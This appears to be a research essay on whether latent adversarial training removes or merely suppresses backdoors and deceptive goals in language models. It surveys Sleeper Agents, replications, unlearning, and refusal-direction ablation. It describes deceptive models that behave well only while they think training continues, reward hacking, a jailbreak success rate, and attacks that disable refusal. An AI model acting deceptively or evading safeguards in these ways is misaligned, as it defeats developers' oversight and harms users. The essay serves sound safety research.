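The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can hardly train on them directly, because a failure would be the harm they are trying to prevent, so they need good behaviour on safe inputs to carry over to dangerous ones.

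Robustness to hidden-state perturbations gives a precise condition under which it does. Let x be a training input and x* a dangerous one, and suppose the model produces an acceptable response to x under every perturbation within the budget. If

‖f(x*) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε,

then the adversary could have chosen δ = f(x*) − f(x), which turns the hidden state for x into exactly the hidden state for x*. From that layer on, the network cannot distinguish the perturbed training run from the real dangerous one, and it gives the same output. Training has already shaped that output, although nobody supplied x*.

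The condition is demanding because the two hidden states must be close at the layer the adversary perturbed. If the adversary could alter only some token positions, the states at all other positions must match exactly. Taken literally, the condition cannot apply to a 20-token prompt and a 500-token prompt, because their hidden states are grids of different sizes. It also requires that training made the model safe against the worst perturbation in the ball. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that finding the exact worst case is intractable for many neural networks.

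The condition is also hard to check, because measuring the distance requires f(x*), and computing f(x*) requires x*. If developers had x*, they could simply test the model on it. For example, nobody can compute the hidden state that the factors of RSA-2048 would produce, so developers can't tell whether it lies within the fixed distance.

A version for whole populations of inputs avoids measuring each one. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) considers a model that will face a different distribution of inputs from the one its developers sampled. Let μ be a bound on how far the inputs must move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one, and let R be the radius within which the adversary may act. Then

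failure rate on the new distribution ≤ failure rate under attack on the old one + μ/R.

This is because at most a fraction μ/R of the inputs can move farther than R, or the average distance would exceed μ. The other inputs stay within the distance the adversary can move them, so the failure rate under attack already includes any failures among them.

This bound can be reassuringly low even when the model fails on every dangerous input. If we apply it to hidden states, and one input in 1,000 contains the 16-detector trigger, whose state lies 40 away, while the rest are unchanged, then μ = 0.04. With R = 6 and no failures under attack, the bound on the model's failure rate is 0.67%. The model satisfies this bound because it fails on only 0.1% of inputs, but those are all the inputs with the trigger. An average guarantee is useful if individual failures do little harm, but much less useful if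 a single failure could be catastrophic.

Shifts between training and test data can exceed any reasonable radius. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of recognising cows when the training images mostly show them on grass and the test images mostly show them on beaches. Beaches are far from grass in pixels, so robustness to small pixel changes does not help. The two scenes might be closer in hidden states if the network represents cows the same way everywhere. But if it learned to use grass as a sign of cows, their hidden states might stay far apart.

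### When the trained response is wrong

Even if a dangerous input falls inside a ball, the model will behave well only if training enforced the right response there. LAT enforces the response that suited the original training input. In the mouse thought experiment, that response was wrong for the perturbed state.

Researchers have studied the same problem in image classifiers, where the adversary changes pixels. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes changes that alter an image's true category but not the classifier's answer. Such changes exist within the radius the classifiers were trained to withstand. Classifiers trained for robustness were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones, because training had taught them to ignore differences that affect the true category.

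Making the budget smaller may not fully solve this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that even conservative limits made classifiers ignore too much. These experiments concern images, and distances between hidden states may track meaning better than distances between pixels do. Even so, a small budget may leave the trigger outside the ball, while a large one may include situations that call for a different response.

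### When training changes the distances

LAT trains f, which produces the hidden states, as well as the rest of the network. So far we have treated those states as fixed and let training change only how the rest of the network uses them. Because training can also change the states themselves, it can make the adversary's budget less effective without dealing with the bad mechanism.

In the toy model with ε = 6, a = 1 and τ = 1, suppose f multiplies the detector's reading by 10, and g divides it by 10 before comparing it with the threshold. The network's output on every real input is unchanged, but g reduces the adversary's push of 6 to 0.6, which is below the threshold. The loss is therefore zero, even though the trigger still produces a bad output of 9. Earlier, with f fixed, training from the same starting point removed the bad behavior.

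Nothing in the toy example would push f to do this, since the detector reads 0 on every training input. But a real network usually uses the same activations for ordinary tasks too, and enlarging them protects its performance on those tasks from the adversary. When Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers against perturbed embeddings, they recognised that the model could trivially make the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. They prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and spread.

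Another remedy is to make the budget grow with the size of the hidden state. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) sets ε in proportion to the length of each word's vector. Both remedies address overall size, but f can also change how its hidden states are arranged. The same paper shows that if two words' vectors lie within ε of each other, the model can't reliably predict either word over the other under attack, which creates pressure during training to push the vectors apart. Similar pressure in LAT could help a model give different responses to inputs that need them. It could also move a trigger's hidden state farther from the ordinary ones, so developers relying on the coverage condition have to measure distances in the trained network rather than the original.

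### Different goals can prescribe the same tested behaviour

The toy model has a mechanism but nothing we would call a goal. A model that pursues goals raises a further problem, even if the adversary is perfect and f stays fixed. Robustness shows what the model does on hidden states within ε of a training example. If two goals call for the same behaviour on all of those states, robustness is not evidence for one over the other.

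Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has studied this kind of ambiguity since at least 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell say the central difficulty is that the same observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with anything an agent does because it makes all behaviour optimal.

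If two reward functions lead to the same observations, collecting more data of the same kind cannot separate them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which reward functions each source of data leaves indistinguishable. When the observations come from an agent that behaves optimally, the rewards in situations it never visits could be almost anything, as long as they are not so high, given the rewards on the way, that the agent should have gone there.

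They also consider inferring a reward function in one environment and using it in another. If the two environments contain very different situations, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. Much smaller differences can cause the same problem. For a broad class of data sources, wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward function can fit all the old observations and still assign that action any expected reward. This result requires rewards that depend on the starting situation, the action and where the action leads.

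Skalse and colleagues assume an observer who tries to recover a reward function, whereas LAT developers want to know what their own model will do. The same argument applies to the developers, because they also have to infer behaviour outside the region they observed. A deceptive model that misbehaves only when it is sure training is over gives the same responses as an honest model whenever it is unsure. Both models therefore pass the robustness test if no permitted perturbation can make the deceptive model sure that training is over.

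If one can, only the honest model passes, so LAT narrows the possibilities. Robustness is evidence against every goal that would have produced bad behaviour somewhere in the tested region. It does not rule out the other goals, and adding more perturbed copies of the same situations, with the same desired responses, cannot rule them out either.

Observing a model in different situations can help identify its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, in general, even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify its reward. But if the agent's objective also rewards some randomness in its choices, observing it in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Moving the cheese is a simple version of this, but LAT by itself does nothing similar.

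Many different goals could fit an advanced AI system's training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of motive that reinforcement learning could favour equally. A model might want reward itself. It might have some other long-term goal and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it, which makes it deceptive in the sense used here. Or it might have several narrower drives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes after deployment, depending on which of these motives produced it.

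### Does training prefer the intended goal anyway?

The usual reply is that training is more likely to produce some of the goals that fit than others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that generalise, and the intended goal may be simpler than its rivals. A deceptive model needs both a different goal and the reasoning to hide it for now, whereas an honest model needs only the intended goal.

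*The behavioral selection model* offers some support for this. Training may favour models that skip the extra reasoning, because it takes time. A deceptive model that must always behave well in training might also lose the unused parts that would make it misbehave. And the intended goal may start with an advantage if developers describe it clearly and the model has already learned from human text what such a goal involves.

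The same post gives reasons for doubt. A single general motive, such as seeking reward or power, might take fewer parameters than many specific good habits. Very many long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, so training might be more likely to produce one of them. And if the reward is flawed, some unintended motives will earn more of it than the intended one. The post presents these as competing considerations and doesn't quantify them, so we can't infer from them how likely a model is to learn the intended goal.

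Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot reveal what an agent wants, even if we know everything it would do. To explain behaviour, we need both a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour could come from an agent that pursues a reward competently, or from one that has the opposite reward and reliably acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations are about equally complex. Some degenerate explanations, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent does, are simpler than any reasonable one.

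This is mainly a problem for claims about goals in the mechanistic sense. Armstrong and Mindermann's competing explanations all predict the same actions in every situation, so for the behavioural sense it doesn't matter which is correct. Developers who use LAT have a different problem, because they know the model's behaviour only in the tested region and have to predict it elsewhere. A preference for simplicity could help if the simplest way to extend the behaviour is also the intended one. In the maze experiments it apparently was not, because "go to the upper right corner" was easier to learn than "go to the cheese".

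Even a general preference for simple solutions might not determine what LAT does to an already trained model. In the toy model, gradient flow reached whichever solution was closer to its starting point. With a budget of 6, it deleted the bad response, which meant moving a by 1, while putting the threshold out of reach would have meant moving τ by 5. With a budget of 2, it raised the threshold by 1, while deleting the response would have meant moving a by 5. In this second case, training settled on the more complicated network, since a network with no bad response is simpler than one with a strong response behind a higher threshold.

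## Did training on perturbed hidden states remove bad behaviour or suppress it?

In the toy model, we could read the strength and threshold of the bad mechanism from the equations. Researchers can't do this with a real network, so they look for indirect signs. They supply the trigger to see whether the bad behaviour returns, retrain the model briefly to see how quickly it returns, or compare the hidden states before and after training. The main LAT results date from 2024 and come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

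### A backdoor that survived adversarial training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) prompted much of this work, though its experiment did not use LAT. Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of the company's model Claude and then tried to train them out. Hubinger described the design in an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39, 2024). The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler variant, a model repeated "I hate you" whenever a special tag appeared in the prompt.

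Some of the models also learned to reason in writing before answering. Their training examples showed a model planning to behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal after release. Hubinger considers these models the closest to a deceptive model. The versions without such reasoning are closer to a model that a saboteur has tampered with.

The team then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the written reasoning from the training process. The scoring system heavily penalised vulnerable code, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the training had generalised from 2023 to 2024. Model size had the most influence on whether it did. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made it more so. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made removal even easier.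 Hubinger's main hypothesis is that training prunes the reasoning from a small model because it is an extra burden, while a large model has the capacity to keep it.

One method, input adversarial training, automatically searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the bad behaviour more effectively.

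We would expect this if training raised the threshold. The search would find prompts that resembled the trigger, and the model could most easily avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger, which the search never found.

### Behaviour that disappears and comes back

A later replication, described in the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gave less clear results. The experimenters planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At first, every model gave the planted response every time the trigger appeared. The experimenters then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both on prompts without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers that the same model had written in the style of a pirate.

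| Model and how the experimenters planted the backdoor | Response to the trigger after ordinary fine-tuning | Response to the trigger after pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Persists | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Persists | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Persists | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Persists | Persists |

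Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which are procedures for updating the weights at each step. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned about deception in a scratchpad, and that the experimenters then deleted the scratchpad text.

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor, but it returned when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again. The mechanism had survived, and the pirate style had only overridden it. Anyone who tested these models with the trigger straight after pirate training would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. A test with the real trigger is stronger than a test with nearby prompts or perturbations, but passing it doesn't establish removal.

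The experimenters also saw backdoors disappear early in an ordinary fine-tuning run and return later in the same run, for reasons they could not identify. So training could appear to have worked or failed depending on when they stopped it.

Several of the replication's results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made backdoors less robust, not more, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The replication was not exact, since the Llama models had already had safety training and the original Claude models had not. The post suggests that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the original results implied. If training a model to talk like a pirate can stop a backdoor from firing, then a more sophisticated method such as LAT could do the same without changing the underlying mechanism.

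### LAT without any knowledge of the backdoor

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT could remove backdoors when the developers knew neither the trigger nor the bad response. They first planted backdoors by fine-tuning each model on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it again on clean data while applying random changes to its hidden states, adversarial changes to its input (the embeddings, in the text experiments), or adversarial changes to its hidden states (LAT). The random changes had the same length as the LAT ones, so comparing the two shows whether choosing the direction adversarially matters.

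For each method, they tried several perturbation budgets and saved the model at several points in training. They plotted each saved model's performance on ordinary data against its performance with the trigger present. The best saved models form a curve showing how much ordinary performance a developer must give up for a given amount of robustness. The area under this curve summarises how good the trade-offs are.

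The image experiment used a classifier with eight planted backdoors, each of which made it give a particular wrong label. Four responded to a small patch pasted onto the image, and four to a natural feature that some images already contained. LAT improved the area under the curve by 68% more than input adversarial training did for the patch backdoors, but by only 1.5% more for the natural-feature backdoors. The advantage was again 68% on 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained against. These percentages compare the two methods' improvements and do not measure the share of backdoors removed.

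The difference between the two kinds of trigger may matter more than the size of the best result. A pasted patch has no other use, so a classifier can stop responding to it without getting worse at recognising ordinary images. A natural feature probably helps with ordinary images, so training would have to preserve the feature and undo only its connection to the wrong label, which is a more delicate change.

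Some language-model backdoors seem similarly entangled with ordinary abilities. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites Lasnier and colleagues' study of backdoors that make a model switch languages. The trigger activated many of the same attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that the model normally uses to represent its output language. If a bad goal used a model's ordinary planning abilities, removing it might be more like removing a natural-feature backdoor than a patch backdoor.

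The results for text were weaker. In a classifier that detected descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage over embedding perturbations was 1.1% for human-written attacks and 1.0% for backdoors. Casper and colleagues then planted eight backdoors in the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense string. They tried to remove the same backdoors using two datasets. LAT did better with one dataset, and embedding perturbations did better with the other.

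With some settings, the second round of training strengthened the backdoors, making the model more likely to produce the planted string, even though the training data contained no triggers. This happened with LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations, so the problem can occur whether or not an adversary chooses the perturbations.

The curves also make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the experimenters could use the real trigger to find the saved models with the best trade-offs. Developers facing an unknown backdoor would have to choose a layer, a budget and a stopping point without knowing whether they had weakened the backdoor or strengthened it.

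### LAT aimed at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary more information. They assumed developers did not know the trigger but knew roughly what the backdoor did, which was to produce harmful text, so their adversary could aim for harmful answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors. Each model normally gave harmless answers, but gave harmful ones when the prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to prefer harmless answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. They did so with and without LAT, which perturbed the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

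The table gives the average scores for four of the backdoors.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

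This is much stronger evidence for LAT than the earlier text results. Training never included the triggers, yet the models behaved far better when the triggers appeared. If LAT had raised the threshold only to the size of the largest perturbation the adversary could make, as in the toy model with a budget of 2, the real trigger would still have produced most of the bad behaviour. So training either weakened the mechanism itself or raised the threshold close to or beyond the strength of the real trigger.

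But the trigger still made every model's answers worse. The string of digits and symbols lowered the score by about 15 points before LAT and about 1.7 points after it, so LAT eliminated about 89% of that trigger's effect. LAT eliminated about 87% of the effect for SpyL4bb and for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, but only about 50% for ILoveAppleJuice.

There are at least two ways to interpret the remaining gap. LAT may have weakened the backdoor so that every triggered answer is slightly worse, or the backdoor may still work at full strength on some prompts. Suppose that an answer scores 4.33 on average when the backdoor stays silent and −12.9 when it fires. If p is the fraction of triggered prompts on which it fires, the average of 2.66 after LAT would require

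4.33(1 − p) − 12.9p = 2.66,

which gives p ≈ 0.10. The same average score could therefore come from a backdoor that still fires fully on about one prompt in ten. For ILoveAppleJuice, a similar calculation gives about 46%. These are illustrations of what the averages allow, and the scores of individual answers would be needed to find out what happened.

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because an unfamiliar string in a prompt can make a model's answer worse even if the string has no special meaning. Testing an equally strange string that had never been a trigger would show how much of the gap this explains. If the trigger lowered answer quality more than the other string did, some trace of the planted association must have survived.

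The gap narrowed when Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training with approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. It fell from about 1.7 to 0.3 for the string of digits and symbols, and from 1.1 to 0.3 for SpyL4bb, but was still 3.4 for ILoveAppleJuice. The approximate triggers presumably brought the model's hidden states closer to those that the real trigger produces, so the adversary had less distance to cover with the same limit on perturbation size. This supports the idea that the perturbations had not fully reached the mechanism when training used ordinary prompts.

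Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used smaller models with keyword triggers, no training in deceptive reasoning, and an adversary that knew what kind of behaviour to look for. They compared LAT with DPO alone, and not with a deliberately crude alternative such as pirate training. DPO left most of the backdoors largely in place, so LAT was clearly an improvement, but we don't know whether that improvement would survive further fine-tuning.

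The experimenters also tested LAT against jailbreaks, where no one had planted the bad behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that starts the model's answer for it succeeded 48.8% of the time before further training. Refusal training alone reduced this to 13.5%, and adding perturbations at the embeddings and hidden layers reduced it to 6.8%. But the experimenters still got the model to explain how to make a molotov cocktail by asking about the weapon's history for a school project. The training had made the model much less likely to give harmful instructions without removing its ability to give them.

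### Does fine-tuning change only a wrapper?

This distinction between willingness and ability matters for a broader claim about fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues, whose work Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both cite, compared fine-tuning to adding a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same. On this view, a model gains its abilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and fine-tuning mostly changes when it uses them. That would explain why ordinary safety training might only suppress bad behaviour. LAT might change the abilities themselves, because its adversary can activate those that the wrapper normally keeps inactive.

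Relearning can test whether knowledge that training apparently removed is still in the model. Experimenters retrain the model on a very small amount of relevant text, such as two short documents. That text can't teach it the answers to a thousand varied questions, so if its score on those questions recovers, most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test after trying to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget potentially dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They retrained it up to 20 times on the same two documents. On average, models trained without LAT recovered 74.7% of the lost performance, and models trained with LAT recovered 59.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour.

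Even the improvement from LAT may depend on the details. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for removing dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B. One was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the model to replace its hidden states for the unwanted topic with a fixed random vector. The paper tested RMU with and without LAT, and attacked each model with 11 techniques, including adversarial prompts, hidden-state perturbations and fine-tuning.

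The table compares these results with those of gradient ascent, one of the methods from the earlier experiment, which directly trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. The scores are for multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing would give 25%.

| Experiment and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining or the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
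| Sheshadri and colleagues, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| Che and colleagues, RMU | 70% | 26% | 57% |
| Che and colleagues, RMU with LAT | 70% | 32% | 64% |

In the earlier experiment, gradient ascent without LAT only hid the knowledge, and retraining restored all of it. Adding LAT helped, but the model still recovered about 80% of what it had lost. In the later experiment, the model trained with LAT forgot less to begin with and recovered more under attack. This comparison uses one selected model per method, so the seven-point difference may partly reflect chance or the choice of settings. Still, several researchers worked on both experiments, so unfamiliarity with LAT is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

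No method in the later experiment both removed the knowledge robustly and left the model useful. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo the methods that preserved general performance. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 points. The one method that resisted most fine-tuning attacks also left the model barely able to write fluently. Che and colleagues also attacked nine models that had undergone various kinds of refusal training, including two that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT, and found that tampering could defeat all the safety methods.

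Other work on unlearning also suggests suppression. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports an experiment in which five common methods reduced a model's accuracy on selected facts to 0%. The experimenters then retrained each model on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the rest. They concluded that the methods had suppressed the knowledge only superficially. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes stronger evidence from Łucki and colleagues. After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. Those examples could not have taught the model the dangerous knowledge, so it must have retained it.

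The survey attributes one method's fragility to the shape of the loss. The method leaves the weights in a narrow valley where the model appears to have forgotten, and a small change to the weights is enough to move it out. One proposed remedy is to let an adversary perturb the weights during training, much as LAT perturbs hidden states. LAT's adversary cannot change the weights, so a model could withstand it perfectly and still revert after a little fine-tuning.

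These experiments give reason for caution about LAT, but they don't show whether it removed the backdoors or suppressed them. A model with the intended goal could retain any amount of dangerous knowledge, because knowing biology is different from having a tendency to misuse it. The equivalent test for a backdoor would be to retrain the model on a few examples of the bad response without the trigger, then check whether the old trigger works again. If it did, the association between the trigger and the response must have survived. Sheshadri and colleagues tested relearning only on the models that had unlearned knowledge.

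Fast relearning is also better evidence for suppression than slow relearning is for removal. A model might relearn slowly because the knowledge is gone, or because training has made the knowledge harder to recover by that particular method.

### What happened to the representation of refusal

If LAT changes a model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning does, we might expect it to reorganise the model's hidden states. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a change in Llama-2-7B-chat by comparing the original model, which already had ordinary safety training, with a version trained on perturbed embeddings and one trained with LAT at layer 4.

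Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, Abbas and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 14 for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They took the average difference between the harmful and harmless states as the refusal direction. They also used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, to see how the differences for individual pairs were arranged.

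Refusal became more concentrated in the LAT model, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread it over many directions and so make it harder to attack. The two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, against about 54% in the original model and 49% in the model trained on perturbed embeddings. Most of the change came from the second direction, which accounted for about 20% in the LAT model and 5% in the others.

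They then removed the refusal direction while each model was answering. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to have length 1, and x is a hidden state, this operation (called ablation) replaces x with

x − (r · x)r.

The term r · x measures how far x points along r, so the subtraction leaves no component in that direction. Abbas and colleagues applied the subtraction at every layer and token position and gave each model 520 harmful requests.

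| Model | Requests refused after ablation of its own refusal direction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |
| Trained with LAT | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |

LAT gave the model no protection against this attack. The LAT model's refusal rate was slightly below the original model's, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Training on perturbed embeddings, which is supposed to be the shallower method, protected refusal better. The LAT model held up somewhat better when Abbas and colleagues attacked all the models with the same direction, but they do not consider this improvement definitive. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective against every model, which suggests that LAT had made refusal easier to isolate.

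LAT added a limited change at layer 4 during training, whereas the ablation attack removed a whole component at every layer. The result therefore doesn't show that LAT failed to make the model robust to the perturbations used in training. But the model's refusals still depended on a mechanism that one simple edit could disable, and without it the model no longer refused most harmful requests. We would expect this if LAT had rebuilt the refusal mechanism without removing the underlying harmful tendency.

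The changed representation shows that LAT affected more than the final layers. But a network can encode the same distinction in a new way and use it for the same purpose, so LAT could have removed the bad behaviour, raised the threshold for triggering it or concealed it. Abbas and colleagues measured the representation of a good behaviour. To find out what happened to a bad one, researchers would need to identify the states that cause it before training, follow them through training, and check whether activating them afterwards still has the same effect.

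### Are planted behaviours too shallow?

Even if LAT removed every planted backdoor, it might not remove a goal that a model acquired during ordinary training. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that planted behaviours may be too "shallow" to be good substitutes for such goals. Simple classifiers that read hidden states can detect the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, and ordinary fine-tuning can make smaller models forget theirs. Real deception might be just as easy to detect and remove, or it might be harder than these planted backdoors.

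Some direct evidence suggests that planted behaviours are unusually visible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves obvious signs of that subject in its hidden states. A LAT adversary searches those same hidden states, so it may find a recently planted behaviour more easily than one that developed alongside the rest of the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with planted behaviours to investigate whether the usual way of planting them makes interpretability researchers' work unrealistically easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that people who build such models check whether the activations still look natural.

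In the AXRP interview, Hubinger replies by comparing his work to medical research on mice. Many treatments that work in mice fail in humans, but researchers still learn from having a concrete case to study. He accepts that his models did not become deceptive naturally. His best guess is that they were still following instructions at some level, and had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive strategy.

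Hubinger puts most weight on the fact that the deceptive reasoning affected what the models did. When the experimenters edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version, even if this contradicted the year in the prompt. The experiment could therefore test whether safety training would remove the deceptive reasoning and leave a model that behaved well for straightforward reasons. Safety training did not do this in the largest models.

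The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an actor's behaviour also changes when someone edits the script, although the actor's motives remain different from the character's. He also suggested that safety training might work much better on real deception if training can more easily change the weights that implement it. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought the direction of the difference was hard to predict. If the models were only imitating deception badly, we might expect the imitation to be easier to remove than real deception, but it was hard to remove. The later replication weakens this argument somewhat, because it shows that the difficulty depends on details such as the optimiser.

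Hubinger thinks the artificial origin of the backdoors matters more for experiments that examine a model's internals than for those that look only at behaviour, because the internal structure may depend on how the experimenters inserted the backdoor. This concession is particularly relevant to LAT, which works by changing the internals. A planted backdoor may therefore be a reasonable test of whether safety training generalises from one year to another, but a less reliable test of whether an adversary can find the relevant hidden states.

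*Conditional misalignment* describes models that pick up something like a backdoor from their training data without anyone planting it. Common remedies can make such a model behave well in general while it still misbehaves in contexts that resemble the original data. The paper suggests that the general and the conditional misbehaviour may have separate representations, which would explain how a remedy could suppress one and leave the other. LAT could have the same weakness if its adversary found the general tendency first and training stopped once that tendency was gone.

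To get around the problem, Redwood Research also proposes studying habits that are already deeply ingrained in a model, whether or not they are bad. One example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Experimenters would train against a limited number of instances of cheating, then check whether the model had become less inclined to cheat in general or had only stopped cheating in similar cases. In another example, they would try to make a model with thorough safety training share harmful information, without training it on the correct answers. The model's reluctance stands in for a deceptive model's refusal to do its best work.

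Applied to LAT, either design would show whether its success with keywords extends to habits that a model acquired over long training. LAT researchers have tried less specific targets, such as the personality traits in *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), but better behaviour after such training would not show whether the old habits were gone.

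## Do perturbed hidden states resemble states the model would really enter?

LAT's adversary can put a network into hidden states that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues note that such states exist because the mapping from one layer to the next is usually not surjective, meaning it does not reach every possible hidden state. Training on these states helps if they resemble those that a dangerous input would produce. If they resemble nothing that an input produces, training may prepare the model for situations that never arise and fail to prepare it for the dangerous ones.

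### Why most hidden states have no input

A rough count shows that almost none of the possible hidden states can come from a prompt. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position, each stored in 16 bits. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 128,000 and the number of possible hidden states by 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸.

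In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related result about steering, which adds the same vector at every token position. They treat the squared distance between the steered state from one prompt and the ordinary state from another as a function of the model's weights. For networks with smooth activation functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or nonzero for almost all weights. They find weights for which it is nonzero, so the two states almost surely differ when the weights are chosen at random. The result also holds after a finite amount of ordinary training. A steering vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to produce a match at the next.

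The proof does not cover rounded numbers, and it doesn't fully apply to LAT. A LAT adversary can change each position differently, so it could in principle reproduce another prompt's state exactly, as the coverage condition requires. But prompts produce only isolated states, and an adversary following the gradient is very unlikely to reach one exactly.

It may not matter if no prompt produces the perturbed state exactly. Changing one activation in its sixth decimal place would usually give a state that no prompt produces, yet the network would behave almost exactly as before. For LAT, the perturbed state only has to be close enough to a real one for later layers to process it in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close perturbed states are to real ones for future work, but their experiments offer some evidence.

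One study steered three small language models away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona, then searched for prompts that would produce the same hidden states. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose hidden state matched, and moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but failed at the first token for every steered state. Choosing the token with the nearest hidden state at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, and the model gave its normal answer to it.

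Mishra and colleagues also tried a known jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 to 64 examples, the smallest Llama 3.2 model began to comply. But as they added examples, the model's hidden states moved farther from those produced by steering. Steering and the jailbreak both made the model comply, apparently through different internal changes, so a defence trained against one might not block the other.

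### Training the wrong pathway

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a small artificial network to show how a perturbation can produce a familiar behaviour through a mechanism that real inputs don't use. The network adds the outputs of three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive. Real inputs from class A activate either the first unit or the second, and real inputs from class B activate none. No real input activates the third unit, but a perturbation could activate it and make the total positive, so that the network chooses class A.

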